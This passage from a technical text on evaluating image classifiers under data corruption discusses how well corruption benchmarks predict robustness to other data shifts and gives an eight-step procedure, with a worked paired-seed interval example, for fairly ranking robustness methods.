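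Success on artificial corruptions may not carry over to new photographs. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Among the non-standard ones, such as those trained for robustness or on extra data, average accuracy under corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but training on them did not give the same benefit. A ranking on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C is therefore evidence about corruptions of that kind, but only weak evidence about other changes in the data.

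Only some corruptions follow the line, so the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy needs checking for each type. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) computes a separate rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under each ImageNet-C corruption for 3,000 architectures. A study of eight methods is too small for precise correlations, but it can report how the methods rank under each type.

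### A procedure for a fair ranking

The following steps deal with each of these causes. They assume networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but most apply to other datasets too.

1. **Choose the main score in advance.** Decide which corruption types and severities count and how much weight each gets. NLL is a reasonable main score if confidence matters, with accuracy and ECE reported beside it.

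2. **Equalise the resources.** Use the same training images and augmentation for every method, and give each the same training time. At test time, allow the same number of network evaluations per image. If one method needs more training time by design, include a single network or a small ensemble that uses the same total.

3. **Set aside photographs for tuning.** Apply the four extra corruption types to images held out from the training set. The ready-made files for these types contain the test photographs, so tuning on them would use the test photographs too.

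4. **Give every method the same number of trials.** Include several noise levels for each method and save the whole curve of clean against corrupted performance. Then fix the settings before opening the test corruptions.

5. **Retrain with new, paired seeds.** Run every method with the same list of seeds, so that each pair of runs shares its data order and, where possible, its initial weights. Pairing helps only if a seed has similar effects on both methods, but it adds no training time.

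6. **Save the prediction for every image.** Report results by corruption type and severity before averaging them. A few ordinary networks of different sizes will also provide a baseline for effective robustness.

7. **Put intervals on the differences.** An interval for each method's own score is less useful, because two such intervals can overlap even when one method is reliably better. When resampling the test set, keep all the corrupted versions of a photograph together.

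8. **Let methods share a rank** if the data do not separate them. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, 95% intervals would suggest one or two differences by chance.

For example, suppose method A's lead over method B in corrupted accuracy is 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.8 points across five paired seeds. The average lead is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 1.03, so the two methods should share a rank. If ten seeds gave the same average and spread, the interval would be 0.2 to 0.8, and A could be ranked above B on these photographs. Resampling the photographs as well would show whether that lead is likely to hold on other photographs.
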